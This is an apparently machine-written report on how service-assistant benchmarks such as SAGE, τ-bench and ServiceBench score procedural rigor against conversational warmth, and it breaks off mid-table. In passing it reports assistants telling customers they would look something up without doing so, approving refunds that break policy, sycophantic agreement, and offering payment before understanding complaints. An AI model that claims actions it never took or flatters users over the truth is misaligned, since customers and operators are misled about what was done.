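# Procedural rigor and conversational warmth in language-model service assistants

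## What procedural rigor and conversational warmth mean in a service assistant

A service assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers a company's customers. It handles refunds, complaints, bookings and health queries. It can do well or badly at following the steps the company's rules prescribe, and at treating the customer kindly. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) call these procedural rigor and conversational warmth in *SAGE*, a benchmark that scores them separately. Some models do much better on one than on the other, which has led people to ask whether the two compete.

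### How a service assistant works

The company writes a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the customer's first message. The prompt contains the rules of the service, often as a standard operating procedure (SOP) that sets out which step to take in each case. The rest of the prompt can be very short. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer service agents, the general instructions fill a few lines: be helpful, always follow the policy, and in each turn either send the customer a message or call a tool, never both.

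A tool is a function in the company's software that the model triggers by writing a command in a fixed format. Some tools only look up information, such as an order or a membership tier, while others change records, for example by issuing a refund or cancelling a flight. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an early test of service assistants with such tools, simulates a shop and an airline. In one airline case, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the assistant has to refuse and then offer to cancel the booking and make a new one, which the policy permits.

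The mock airline's software enforces some of the rules. For example, it returns an error if the assistant enters a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as text. The free baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the assistant has to work out how many bags to charge for, and the software doesn't stop it from charging for the wrong number.

The customer sees the assistant's messages, but the company's records change only through tool calls, so an assistant can tell a customer that a request is approved when the records haven't changed. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an executed tool call as the assistant's decision and gives no credit for approval in words alone. One of the tested models, Muse Glimmer 30B, made no tool calls in 660 of its 1,452 customer service conversations. It often wrote that it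 would look something up, then ended its turn without doing so.

### Rigor, warmth, empathy and chat quality

Procedural rigor is how faithfully an assistant follows the steps and rules of a service process and keeps to the actions it permits, so a correct outcome alone is not enough to show it. *τ-bench* grades the final state of the database and whether the customer received the necessary information. Yao and colleagues concede that an assistant could therefore pass after issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy. Other tests assess the steps themselves. *Beyond IVR* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks mostly measured tool use or task completion, and introduces a score for adherence to multi-step policies. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) cover whether the assistant called tools only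 when needed, chose the right ones, entered the right values and stayed within its authority.

A model's score can be much lower when it is graded on following the required steps as well as reaching the correct decision. With its reasoning mode off, MiniMax M3 reached the correct decision in 82% of the conversations that Deng and colleagues ran, but completed only 23% of them as the policy required, usually because it skipped a look-up.

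Conversational warmth is friendliness, care and attention to feelings expressed in the assistant's wording. Empathy is narrower and means showing an understanding of the user's feelings and situation. "Have a wonderful day!" is warm but not empathetic, because it shows no understanding of the person who receives it. Researchers measure empathy either by having a machine grade the transcript or by asking users what they felt, and the two kinds of score are not interchangeable.

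Chat quality is a benchmark's score for the conversational side of a reply, and it usually covers more than warmth. In *SAGE*, for instance, human-like manner and emotional tone make up a quarter of the score, and the rest covers language, usefulness, satisfaction and compliance with instructions. A fluent, accurate assistant may therefore score high even if it is rather cold. A model's profile is its pair of scores, one for procedure and one for conversation.

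### A refund two days after the deadline

In an invented case, a shop refunds unworn boots up to 30 days after delivery. After that, the assistant must refuse the refund and offer to pass the case to a supervisor. A customer writes on day 32, upset and wanting her $80 back. Her father has been in hospital, and she forgot about the boots. The assistant looks up the order and confirms the delivery date. It could then reply in one of four ways.

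| Action and wording | Reply | Procedural rigor | Conversational warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, warm wording | "I'm sorry about your father, and I can see how the return slipped. The 30 days ended on Tuesday, so I can't refund the boots, but a supervisor can review your case today. Shall I pass it on?" | High | High |
| Right action, cold wording | "The return period ended on Tuesday. I can't refund the boots. A supervisor can review the case." | High | Low |
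| Wrong action, warm wording | "I'm so sorry about your father. Please don't worry about the date. I've refunded the $80, and I hope he's home soon." | Low | High |
| Wrong action, cold wording | "Refund of $80 issued." | Low | Low |

The warm refund would probably please this customer most, and a satisfaction survey sent that evening would not reveal the breach. Finding it requires comparing the refund with the rule. Chat quality scores are harder to predict. Under a rubric that also rewards accuracy and compliance, the cold refusal loses marks for its manner and the warm refund loses them on accuracy and compliance, so the two could score similarly.

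Rigor includes following the procedure when it favors the customer. If the customer had written on day 28, refusing the refund would have been the breach. A customer's feelings can also affect which action is right, not just how the assistant words its reply. In one *SAGE* procedure, a customer who faces a cancellation penalty goes to a human agent only if they are discontented, so an assistant that misreads the customer's mood takes the wrong action.

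### Why warmth is neither agreement nor generosity

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of what is true or right. If the customer insists that the 30 days run from the day she opened the box, but the shop counts from delivery, an assistant that tells her she is right is echoing a false claim, which *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls sycophantic agreement. If the shop did count from opening, the same words would be genuine agreement. Gushing over what a devoted daughter she is would be sycophantic praise, which can accompany a right or wrong answer. The warm refusal in the table avoids both kinds of sycophancy by acknowledging her situation without conceding the date.

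Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, make the same distinction with the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge bad. The model can show that it understands the user's view and still point out the poem's flaws. If it instead replies with a curt "I like the poem," it is being sycophantic without being warm.

Warmth and sycophancy are hard to tell apart in practice because they share so much vocabulary. Isley and colleagues took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, chose comments that said the poster had, and had a language model rewrite them to engage more with the poster's side. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored as markedly more sycophantic on four common indicators, including validation and positivity. A low sycophancy score on such measures may therefore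 partly reflect coldness, and a study that reports that an assistant became warmer and more sycophantic needs to show that the assistant's answers changed as well as its tone.

Generosity is separate from both rigor and warmth. Research on service failures distinguishes symbolic recovery, such as an apology or an explanation, from utilitarian recovery, which gives the customer something tangible. Goodwill, meaning money or credit that a service agent offers at its discretion after a failure, is a form of utilitarian recovery. If the shop let its assistant hand out $10 vouchers, the assistant could do so without saying anything kind.

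*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated complaints from five industries. Qwen3-32B offered more goodwill than DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every industry, and spent 40.2% more overall, but GPT-5 graded its interpersonal handling lower in each one. Llama 3.3 70B offered the least and also scored near the bottom. Assistants often offered compensation before they had understood the complaint, so a payment can take the place of attention to the customer.

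### Warmth and competence in social judgment

The social psychologists Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007) that people judge others on two main dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth concerns whether someone means well or ill, and competence concerns whether they can act on those intentions. The three had set out the model with Xu in a 2002 paper on stereotypes, where they found that many groups attract mixed judgments. Their respondents tended to see elderly people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but cold.

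Competence is a poor match for procedural rigor, because competence in this model is an impression and the customer with the boots has never seen the SOP. She may see an assistant that gives her an instant refund as highly competent, and one that correctly refuses as obstructive. Similarly, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a language model's warmth by how far its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, and a customer may infer intent from a refusal as well as from the words around it.

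An experimenter can reduce this problem by holding the substance fixed and varying the style. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) did this with a chatbot that guided people across a map to an embassy. One version was friendly and encouraging, the other brief and task-focused, and both followed the same route. The substance was still not entirely fixed, because the friendly version sometimes added remarks about nearby landmarks.

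### How developers train and grade the models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example replies that the model learns to imitate. A company that wants warmer refusals can train the model on several thousand examples of them. The model may also learn habits the company didn't intend. For instance, if the warm examples give in to customers' requests more often, the model may learn to do the same.

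Reinforcement learning (RL) uses scores instead of examples. The model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Training does not directly encourage or discourage anything the score leaves out. The check in *τ-bench* multiplies two values, each 0 or 1, one for the correct final database and one for the required information. Both refusals in the boots case could earn a 1 under such a check, so training on it alone would not directly favor the warm one.

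Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Here, such a model might note the delivery date, count the days and find the rule before writing to the customer. Whether this training makes the message colder is an empirical question.

A machine judge is a language model that grades another model's replies against a rubric. It is cheap enough to run on thousands of conversations, but because its grades are also a model's output, researchers need to compare them with human ratings. Researchers often don't need a machine judge to assess procedural rigor, because a program can check the tool calls against the rules.

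### Three meanings of "trade-off"

People who say that rigor and warmth trade off may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

The weakest claim is that models that are good at one quality tend to be worse at the other. Testing this correlation requires scores for many models on both qualities, and a measure of warmth that does not also count rule-following, since any overlap pushes the two scores together. The models should also have similar general ability, because a strong model may beat a weak one on both qualities, which would hide any conflict between the two.

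Deng and colleagues come close to such a test. They compared task completion with a machine-judged score for whether the assistant met the needs simulated customers voiced, such as an explanation of the rule behind a decision. Across 14 models the rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order on both scores and −1 the reverse order. Some models were still much stronger on one score than the other. Grok 4.6 completed about 84% of cases and scored 65.6% on needs, while GLM 5.3 Flash completed 56% and scored 74.9%.

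Single conversations lean the same way, and all four combinations occur in large numbers:

| | Met every critical need | Left a critical need unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 3,912 | 2,720 |
| Failed the task | 1,407 | 1,644 |

Assistants met the critical needs in 59% of the conversations where they completed the task and in 46% of those where they failed. This is evidence against a general conflict between following procedure and serving the person. It is weaker evidence about warmth, because an assistant can give a requested explanation in a cold tone.

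A second, causal claim is that training a model for one quality damages the other. Comparing different models does little to test this, because they differ in too many ways. Researchers have to test the same model's procedural rigor before and after training it for warmth. They also need a control, since any further training might do harm. Ibrahim and colleagues supplied one by training some of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The reverse experiment, which trains for procedure and measures warmth, needs the same before-and-after tests and a control. The causal claim could hold even if the two qualities were positively correlated across models. The best models might lead on both, yet each might still lose some rigor when a developer made it warmer.

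The remaining claim is that a designer with limited words, time or training effort must choose between rigor and warmth. In the boots case, the warm refusal takes 38 words and the cold one 17. Under a 20-word limit, the designer has to drop the sympathy or part of the substance, while under a 40-word limit there is no conflict. A test of this claim would vary the limit while holding the model fixed, and record the warmest reply the model can produce at a given level of rigor. If maximum warmth rises as the limit loosens, the limit explains the conflict. The conflict has another cause if maximum warmth stays the same however many words, seconds or training examples the designer adds.

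## A benchmark that scores procedure and conversation separately

In April 2026, Shi and colleagues published scores for 27 models on their benchmark, *SAGE*, which grades each reply against the company's procedure and, separately, as conversation. These scores can be used to test whether models that follow procedure well tend to be colder. Across the 27 models, the two scores mostly rise together, although Shi and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between procedural rigor and linguistic flair.

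### From a written procedure to a graph

Companies usually write an SOP as ordinary prose full of conditions, which makes it hard for a program to check whether an assistant followed it. Shi and colleagues therefore turn each SOP into a directed graph, a set of points connected by one-way arrows. Some points are decisions, such as whether the customer has a contract, and others are actions, such as changing the customer's package. Which arrow the assistant should follow depends partly on the company's records and partly on what the customer says. The assistant has to sort what the customer says into fixed categories, which *SAGE* calls classification fields.

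The telecom procedure has four of these fields. The assistant records whether the customer wants to enquire, change or cancel, whether they seem inclined to take the package on offer, whether they prefer data or voice, and whether they are calm or discontented. It can then change the package, say goodbye politely, or transfer the customer to a human.

Suppose a customer under contract wants to switch packages and would owe a penalty of 100. The procedure has seven stages, and this case passes through five of them:

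- **Stage 1:** The assistant fills in the four fields.
- **Stage 2:** The customer wants a change, so the case goes to stage 4.
- **Stage 4:** The customer has a contract, so the case goes to stage 5.
- **Stage 5:** The penalty is not zero, so the case goes to stage 7.
- **Stage 7:** A calm customer gets the new package, and a discontented one goes to a human.

The telecom graph has 36 valid paths, some of which would rarely come up by chance. Shi and colleagues first sample customers evenly by what they want. For any path that still has too few cases, they work backward and write a customer and an account that would lead to it.

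The other five scenarios are e-commerce refunds, parcel delivery, property management, airline refunds and online courses. E-commerce is the most complex, with branches for shipping status, who was at fault and the customer's credit level. The online course procedure also checks the customer's history for signs of a malicious refund request.

### The simulated conversation

A language model plays the customer. Its prompt specifies a goal, a personality, the account details and a level of hostility. In the telecom scenario, the prompt also includes instructions to keep messages between 5 and 15 words, reveal details gradually and not give up before the problem is solved.

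The assistant receives the SOP as text, along with the relevant account records. In each turn it must produce its classification fields, the path it took through the stages, an action and a chat message for the customer, all in a single block of JSON, a format that software can split into labeled parts. The telecom prompt limits the chat message to 40 words and puts it last, after a brief explanation of the assistant's reasoning. Every model therefore writes some reasoning before it addresses the customer, even if it wasn't trained as a reasoning model.

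In *SAGE*, the assistant only names the step it would take, and unlike in *τ-bench*, no record changes. *SAGE* can therefore show whether a model works out the right step from the information it has, but not whether the model would skip a look-up, which was the usual failure in Deng and colleagues' tests.

### How the scores work

Three machine judges read the conversation and fill in the classification fields themselves, and the majority answer becomes the reference. A rule engine, which is an ordinary program, then follows the graph using those fields and the account records. It arrives at one correct path and one correct action. The procedural score, which Shi and colleagues call logical compliance, has three parts:

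**Logic = 0.4 × classification + 0.4 × path + 0.2 × action**

The classification score is the share of fields that match the reference. The path score is the share of the correct stages that the assistant listed, |*p* ∩ *p\**| / |*p\**|, where *p* is the set of stages the assistant listed and *p\** is the set on the correct path. The action score is 1 for the correct action and 0 for any other.

The judges also give the chat message 3, 6 or 9 points on each of five dimensions. One judge's score is:

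**Chat = 0.20 × language + 0.25 × human-like manner and emotion + 0.25 × usefulness + 0.15 × user satisfaction + 0.15 × compliance with instructions**

*SAGE* averages the three judges' scores and reports the result on a scale of 0 to 100. The averaging is a precaution, because in a side experiment with Qwen models, judges tended to favor their own replies. The overall score then puts most of the weight on procedure:

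**Overall = 0.8 × logic + 0.2 × chat**

These weights give the final action only 16% of the overall score, less than the chat message gets, even though the action matters most to the customer's account. Human-like manner and emotion, the part closest to conversational warmth, makes up 5%.

An assistant can also score well on logic while taking the wrong action. In the telecom case above, suppose the customer is discontented but the assistant records them as calm. It gets three of four fields right, lists all five stages correctly, and then changes the package when it should have transferred the customer to a human. Its logic score is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 70 on the 100-point scale. Only five of the 27 models averaged 70 or more.

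The path formula also doesn't penalize extra stages, so an assistant that listed all seven stages in every case would always get full marks for its path.

### What the 27 models scored

The models range from small open ones with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to proprietary systems such as Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced many of them. The scores below are averages over the six scenarios.

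| Model | Logic | Chat | Overall | Average reply length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.10 | 74.68 | 72.62 | 43.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.10 | 77.38 | 71.56 | 93.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.27 | 71.89 | 71.40 | 48.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.08 | 68.11 | 71.29 | 27.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.00 | 61.94 | 68.39 | 38.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 66.59 | 75.29 | 68.33 | 61.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.31 | 60.70 | 66.79 | 18.59 |
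| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.06 | 55.85 | 64.02 | 13.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.57 | 57.11 | 63.88 | 25.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.36 | 38.64 | 37.62 | 44.70 |

Shi and colleagues single out DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 as models whose responses emphasize logic and are often less warm as a result. They describe MiniMax-M2.1 as the opposite, with a moderate logic score and the second-highest chat score.

Individual pairs like these can make a trade-off look stronger than it is. DeepSeek-R1 beats MiniMax-M2.1 by 3.4 points on logic and loses by 13.4 on chat. But Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each beat DeepSeek-R1 on both.

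### Testing the trade-off across all the models

Across the 27 models, the correlation between logic and chat scores is 0.78. This report calculated that figure from the scores Shi and colleagues published, since they don't give a correlation. If rigor and warmth generally competed, the correlation would be negative.

One very weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, contributes a lot to that correlation. It failed to produce valid JSON in 44% of its outputs, which probably lowered both of its scores. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.62.

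The remaining models still differ widely in general ability, which could hide a conflict between rigor and warmth. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in areas such as math, coding and reasoning, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. The rank correlation between logic and chat in *SAGE* is 0.64, slightly lower than for a typical pair of AI benchmarks. General ability could therefore explain why the two scores rise together, without any special link between rigor and warmth.

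Epoch AI also warns that such correlations rise when the models come from a wide range of dates, since old models do badly on nearly everything. A wide range of sizes should have a similar effect. Keeping only the 20 models with logic scores above 64, which all score well above the other seven, reduces the problem and gives a correlation of 0.45. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.74, so the true correlation among models of similar ability could be close to zero, though there is no sign in these scores that it is strongly negative.

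Part of the correlation could also come from how *SAGE* defines chat quality. The chat score includes compliance with instructions and accuracy of information, so a model that misunderstands the procedure may lose marks on both scores. A separate score for human-like manner and emotion would be a cleaner measure of warmth, but the main results give only each model's total.

Shi and colleagues report that each of the five dimensions tracks the total chat score across models with an R² above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit. If manner and emotion fit the total that closely, and the total correlates with logic at 0.78, then manner and emotion must each correlate with logic at 0.54 or higher. So the overlap in definitions probably doesn't fully explain the correlation with logic.

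Shi and colleagues take the close fit as evidence that the rubric is consistent, but it would also appear if the judges formed one general impression of a reply and marked all five dimensions to match.

A later benchmark has a worse version of the same problem. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had machine judges grade 17 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models' average scores for workflow adherence and communication quality correlate at about 0.95. However, the same judges gave both scores from the same transcripts, and good communication isn't necessarily warm.

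### Which models lean toward procedure

If logic and chat scores rise together, a model's profile is best judged by comparing its chat score with the usual chat score of models with similar logic scores. A straight line fitted to the scores of the 27 models rises by 0.84 chat points for each logic point. Models above the line lean toward conversation, and those below it toward procedure.

MiniMax-M2.1 is 10.6 points above the line and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 9.7 above. DeepSeek-R1 is 5.7 points below it and GPT-4.1 is 5.5 below, so Shi and colleagues are right that both lean toward procedure. But Qwen3-14B leans further, at 6.7 points below, and Llama-3.3-70B leans furthest, at 8.4 below. Llama-3.3-70B attracts less attention because its logic score is ordinary.

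Models from the same family also tend to deviate in the same direction. Both Claude models and all three Gemini models are above the line, while four of the five Qwen3 models are below it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern. A single dimension of general capability explained about half of the variation in benchmark scores, and a second, much weaker one mostly separated Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models were relatively good at agentic tasks and worse at vision and math, which Epoch AI suggests reflects Anthropic's priorities.

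Developers' choices may also explain some of the uneven profiles in *SAGE*, but the scores alone don't show which choices. Shi and colleagues suggest that some models, such as MiniMax-M2.1, are optimized for human-like interaction. MiniMax's launch announcement gives this little support. It presents M2.1 mainly as a model for programming and office work, and mentions dialogue only briefly near the end of its list of highlights, where it promises more detailed and structured replies.

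### Longer replies and higher chat scores

More detailed replies may be enough to raise a chat score. GPT-4.1's messages averaged 18.59 characters and scored 60.70, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's averaged 93.42 and scored 77.38. Across all 27 models, reply length and chat score correlate at 0.57. Llama-3.1-8B again skews the correlation, this time because it wrote fairly long messages but scored very low. Without it, the correlation is 0.82, higher than the correlation between logic and chat scores.

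The lengths are puzzling because 18 characters hold only three or four English words. The telecom customer's prompt also allows Chinese, in which 18 characters can make a full sentence, so Chinese conversations may have lowered the averages. The unit may also be wrong.

Longer messages may score higher because they have room for an apology, an explanation and the next step, and the rubric explicitly rewards comprehensive information. But judges may also prefer longer text even when it is no better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question under the same judge and found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of about 1.3 places in the ranking.

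Logic and chat scores are still correlated after adjusting for reply length, at 0.59 among the 26 models other than Llama-3.1-8B. The adjustment does change which models look cold. GPT-4.1's chat score is within a point of what its logic score and reply length predict, so its low score may mostly reflect brevity. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer messages than DeepSeek-V3.2 but scored 6 points lower on chat. Its chat score is about 5 points below the prediction, the largest shortfall of any model, so the judges disliked something about its replies other than brevity.

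The 40-word limit probably didn't force GPT-4.1 to choose between rigor and warmth. Its messages averaged under 19 characters, which can't be more than 19 words in any language, so it typically left at least half its allowance unused and could have been warmer without dropping any substance. *SAGE* doesn't show whether a prompt asking for warmer messages would have made the model use that room, or whether its logic would have suffered.

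### How the weights decide the ranking

DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.1 have very different profiles but almost the same overall score, 68.39 and 68.33. This near-tie depends entirely on the choice to give chat a weight of 20%. If *w* is the weight on chat, their overall scores are:

- **DeepSeek-R1:** 70.00 − 8.06*w*
- **MiniMax-M2.1:** 66.59 + 8.70*w*

The two are equal when *w* is about 0.2035. Raising the weight on chat from 20% to 21% would therefore put MiniMax-M2.1 ahead. Larger changes move both models a long way, as their ranks among the 27 models show:

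| Model | Logic only | 20% chat | 50% chat | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 19 | 22 | 23 |

Shi and colleagues chose their weights to prioritize procedure while still counting the user's experience. That priority is reasonable for refunds, but the data don't show that 80/20 is the correct ratio. A company that handles bereavement claims might want a different one. It might also reject any weighted average, because a charming message could then make up for a wrong action. To avoid this, it could set a minimum logic score and use the chat score only to choose among the models that pass.

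### The execution gap

Models were much better at understanding the customer than at choosing the right action. Shi and colleagues call this the execution gap. In the boots case, an assistant with this gap would correctly note that the customer wrote on day 32 and then issue the refund anyway. The table gives the average accuracy of all the models on each part of the logic score.

| Scenario | Classification | Path | Action |
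|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce refund | 88.0 | 66.0 | 29.5 |
| Airline refund | 72.5 | 64.4 | 29.4 |
| Parcel delivery | 66.9 | 64.3 | 32.3 |
| Online education | 80.2 | 67.0 | 43.0 |
| Property service | 64.0 | 67.2 | 57.1 |
| Telecom package | 65.9 | 74.6 | 58.7 |
| **Average** | **72.9** | **67.3** | **41.7** |

In e-commerce, models filled in 88% of the fields correctly but chose the right action less than 30% of the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that models struggle to work through the many dependent conditions in a complex procedure.

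That is probably true, but some of the gap comes from the scoring. Classification gives partial credit for each field, while the action is either right or wrong. If an action depended on four fields, and a model had an independent 88% chance of getting each one right, it would get all four right only 60% of the time. Faulty reasoning about the procedure could explain the large remaining gap between 60% and 29.5%. The number of possible actions also matters. A model guessing at random among the three telecom actions would be right a third of the time, and less often if there were more options.

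The gap matters when comparing rigor and warmth because the logic score largely hides it. The models chose the wrong action more often than the right one, but their average logic score of 64.4 is close to their average chat score of 62.9, which might suggest that they were about equally good at procedure and conversation. A customer cares more about whether the refund arrives than whether the assistant filled in most of the fields.

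### Hostile customers and steady politeness

*SAGE* simulates customers at three levels of difficulty. At the lowest, customers are friendly and want something the service provides. At the middle level, they have complications such as unpaid bills, or criticize the service without hostility. At the highest, they are aggressive or face an emergency, and demand an immediate solution.

The average logic score fell from 69.2 at the lowest level to 59.8 at the highest, while the average chat score fell only from 63.1 to 61.2. Shi and colleagues call this empathy resilience. The assistants stayed polite under pressure even as they made more procedural mistakes, so a polite transcript is a poor guide to whether the assistant acted correctly.

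The averages conceal large differences between scenarios:

| Scenario | Logic, friendly | Logic, hostile | Chat, friendly | Chat, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivery | 84.0 | 54.5 | 55.2 | 63.6 |
| E-commerce refund | 74.8 | 58.1 | 66.2 | 62.0 |
| Online education | 78.1 | 62.0 | 66.1 | 64.9 |
| Telecom package | 67.7 | 55.2 | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| Airline refund | 46.3 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
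| Property service | 64.4 | 68.8 | 67.9 | 60.0 |

Parcel delivery fits the description of empathy resilience best, since the logic score fell sharply while the chat score improved. In the telecom scenario, both scores fell. Property service shows the reverse, with better logic and worse chat when customers were hostile.

It's also unclear how much of the fall in logic is due to hostility. The hostile customers have different and often harder problems, so the comparison changes the task as well as the customer's mood. A cleaner experiment would give the assistant the same case twice, once with a friendly customer and once with an angry one.

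"Empathy" overstates what held steady. Human-like manner and emotion was the weakest of the chat score's five dimensions, averaging 57.3 compared with 69.7 for language. The judges may have been rewarding fluent, courteous sentences more than any understanding of why the customer was angry.

Long conversations produced a similar split. In property service, the average logic score fell from 64.6 at turn 5 to 55.5 at turn 15, while the chat score fell from 65.4 to 62.8. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to models losing track as the history grows. Another possibility is that easy cases end early, leaving harder ones by turn 15. In parcel delivery, the logic score rose slightly over the same turns.

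Tone seems less sensitive than procedure to a difficult conversation. On average, the assistants' chat scores didn't rise when their logic scores fell, so neither pattern is a trade-off of rigor for warmth.

### No real customers took part

Shi and colleagues suggest that human-like interaction can sometimes make up for small procedural slips in the user's overall perception, but this is a conjecture. A language model played every customer, and the user satisfaction score is a machine judge's estimate of how well the reply met the customer's needs. No real customers reported whether a kind message made a mistake easier to forgive.

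Other research casts doubt on simulated customers as substitutes for people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in *τ-bench* and compared them with 31 simulators. Most of the general-purpose simulators inflated the assistant's success rate, which was 63.6% with people but as high as 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to be wordier and more polite than people, and to volunteer more information. GPT-4o used polite language in 49% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15.3% for people.

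*SAGE* addresses some of these faults by instructing its simulated customers to write short messages, disclose information gradually and, at the highest level, be openly hostile. These instructions may not make the customers realistic. When Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt designed to make a simulator more human, some of its behavior improved but its overall resemblance to people got worse.

The choice of simulator can also affect the scores. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant in *τ-bench*'s shop and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That 8.9-point gap is about twice the 4.3 points between first and seventh place in *SAGE*'s overall ranking, though *SAGE* uses a different measure.

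Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers underestimated the assistant's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The mismatch was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, so a ranking based on simulation may be less reliable for some customers than others.

One result from Zhou and colleagues bears on the conjecture about forgiveness. Their participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed *τ-bench*'s automatic check to be successful, and rated the quality of failed and passed conversations almost identically. Some of those failures may have been errors in the check, which later audits found to have problems. Still, people may often miss a procedural slip, in which case warmth wouldn't need to make up for it. Testing whether warmth makes any difference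 would require experiments that vary the assistant's tone while keeping the slip the same.

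## Benchmarks of complaints, support workflows and patient service

Most customers in *SAGE* want something routine, such as a new phone package. Complaints are harder to handle, because the company has already let the customer down and the assistant has to decide what to offer in return. Ng and colleagues built ServiceBench entirely from complaints. In their tests, models that handled the process well usually treated the customer well too, and giving the models a written procedure improved both.

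### A customer who reveals the facts gradually

Ng and colleagues started from public exchanges on X between customers and companies such as Delta, Hilton and Walmart. They sorted the complaints into 184 categories across airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride-hailing and delivery. Posts on X rarely include all the details, so they used language models to expand each complaint into a full account, then selected and edited 2,500 cases by hand. The accounts average 291 words.

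A language model, usually GPT-5, plays the customer. Its prompt contains the full account, a personality and an idea of what would be fair. The customer opens with a message of no more than 50 words and reveals the rest as the conversation goes on. The assistant sees only a short summary of the complaint and the company's record, and has to ask about anything else. The conversation ends when the customer accepts the assistant's handling or gives up.

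The assistant can offer three kinds of financial remedy. A refund returns what the customer paid, compensation covers a loss the failure caused, and goodwill is a voucher or credit of up to $200. Under the prompt, the assistant may offer goodwill only if the company was at fault or the customer was significantly affected, and it must start with the lowest reasonable amount.

### Three kinds of justice

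Ng and colleagues grade the conversations using justice theory, for which they cite Smith, Bolton and Wagner's 1999 model of customer satisfaction after a service failure. According to this theory, customers judge more than the remedy. They also care about how staff treated them and how the company handled the case. GPT-5 reads each finished conversation and gives it three scores from 1 to 5:

- **Interactional justice** is fair personal treatment. The assistant has to respond to this customer's particular concern and feelings, and earns nothing for politeness, fluency or generosity alone.
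- **Procedural justice** is a fair and clear process. The assistant should explain what the company knows, what is still uncertain and what will happen next. Vague promises to escalate the case lower the score.
- **Distributive justice** is a fair outcome. The remedy should match the harm and the company's responsibility for it. Refusing an excessive demand costs nothing, but breaking the rules on remedies does.

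Interactional justice is close to empathy as scored by a machine judge, but procedural justice differs from procedural rigor. If the assistant in the boots case refunded the $80 and clearly explained what would happen next, it might score well on procedural justice despite breaking the 30-day rule. ServiceBench has no company policy manuals or working tools, so it offers little evidence on whether an assistant took the prescribed steps. The main exception is the rules on remedies, which count toward distributive justice.

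The table averages the results over the five industries. Several of the models are old, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

| Model | Interactional | Procedural | Distributive | Customers who gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.54 | 3.40 | 4.00 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 3.94 | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.94 | 2.93 | 3.43 | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.78 | 2.68 | 3.42 | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.53 | 2.50 | 3.23 | 41.5% |
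| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.31 | 2.38 | 2.93 | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.24 | 2.19 | 2.87 | 42.7% |

Every model was better at choosing remedies than at handling the person or the process. The models did best on complaints with an obvious remedy, such as a hazardous product, and worst on those that needed investigation, such as a failure to follow up on missing baggage.

The interactional and procedural scores rank the seven models almost identically. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5 trade places, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro ahead on personal treatment and GPT-5 slightly ahead on process. However, the same judge gave both scores, so a good general impression could have raised both.

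### Goodwill before understanding

Ng and colleagues measured how early the assistants offered money by splitting each customer's account into separate facts and counting how many had come out by the time of the first goodwill offer.

| Model | First offer in turn 1 | In turn 2 | In turn 3 or later | No offer | Facts revealed by first offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.8% | 48.2% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 26.0% |
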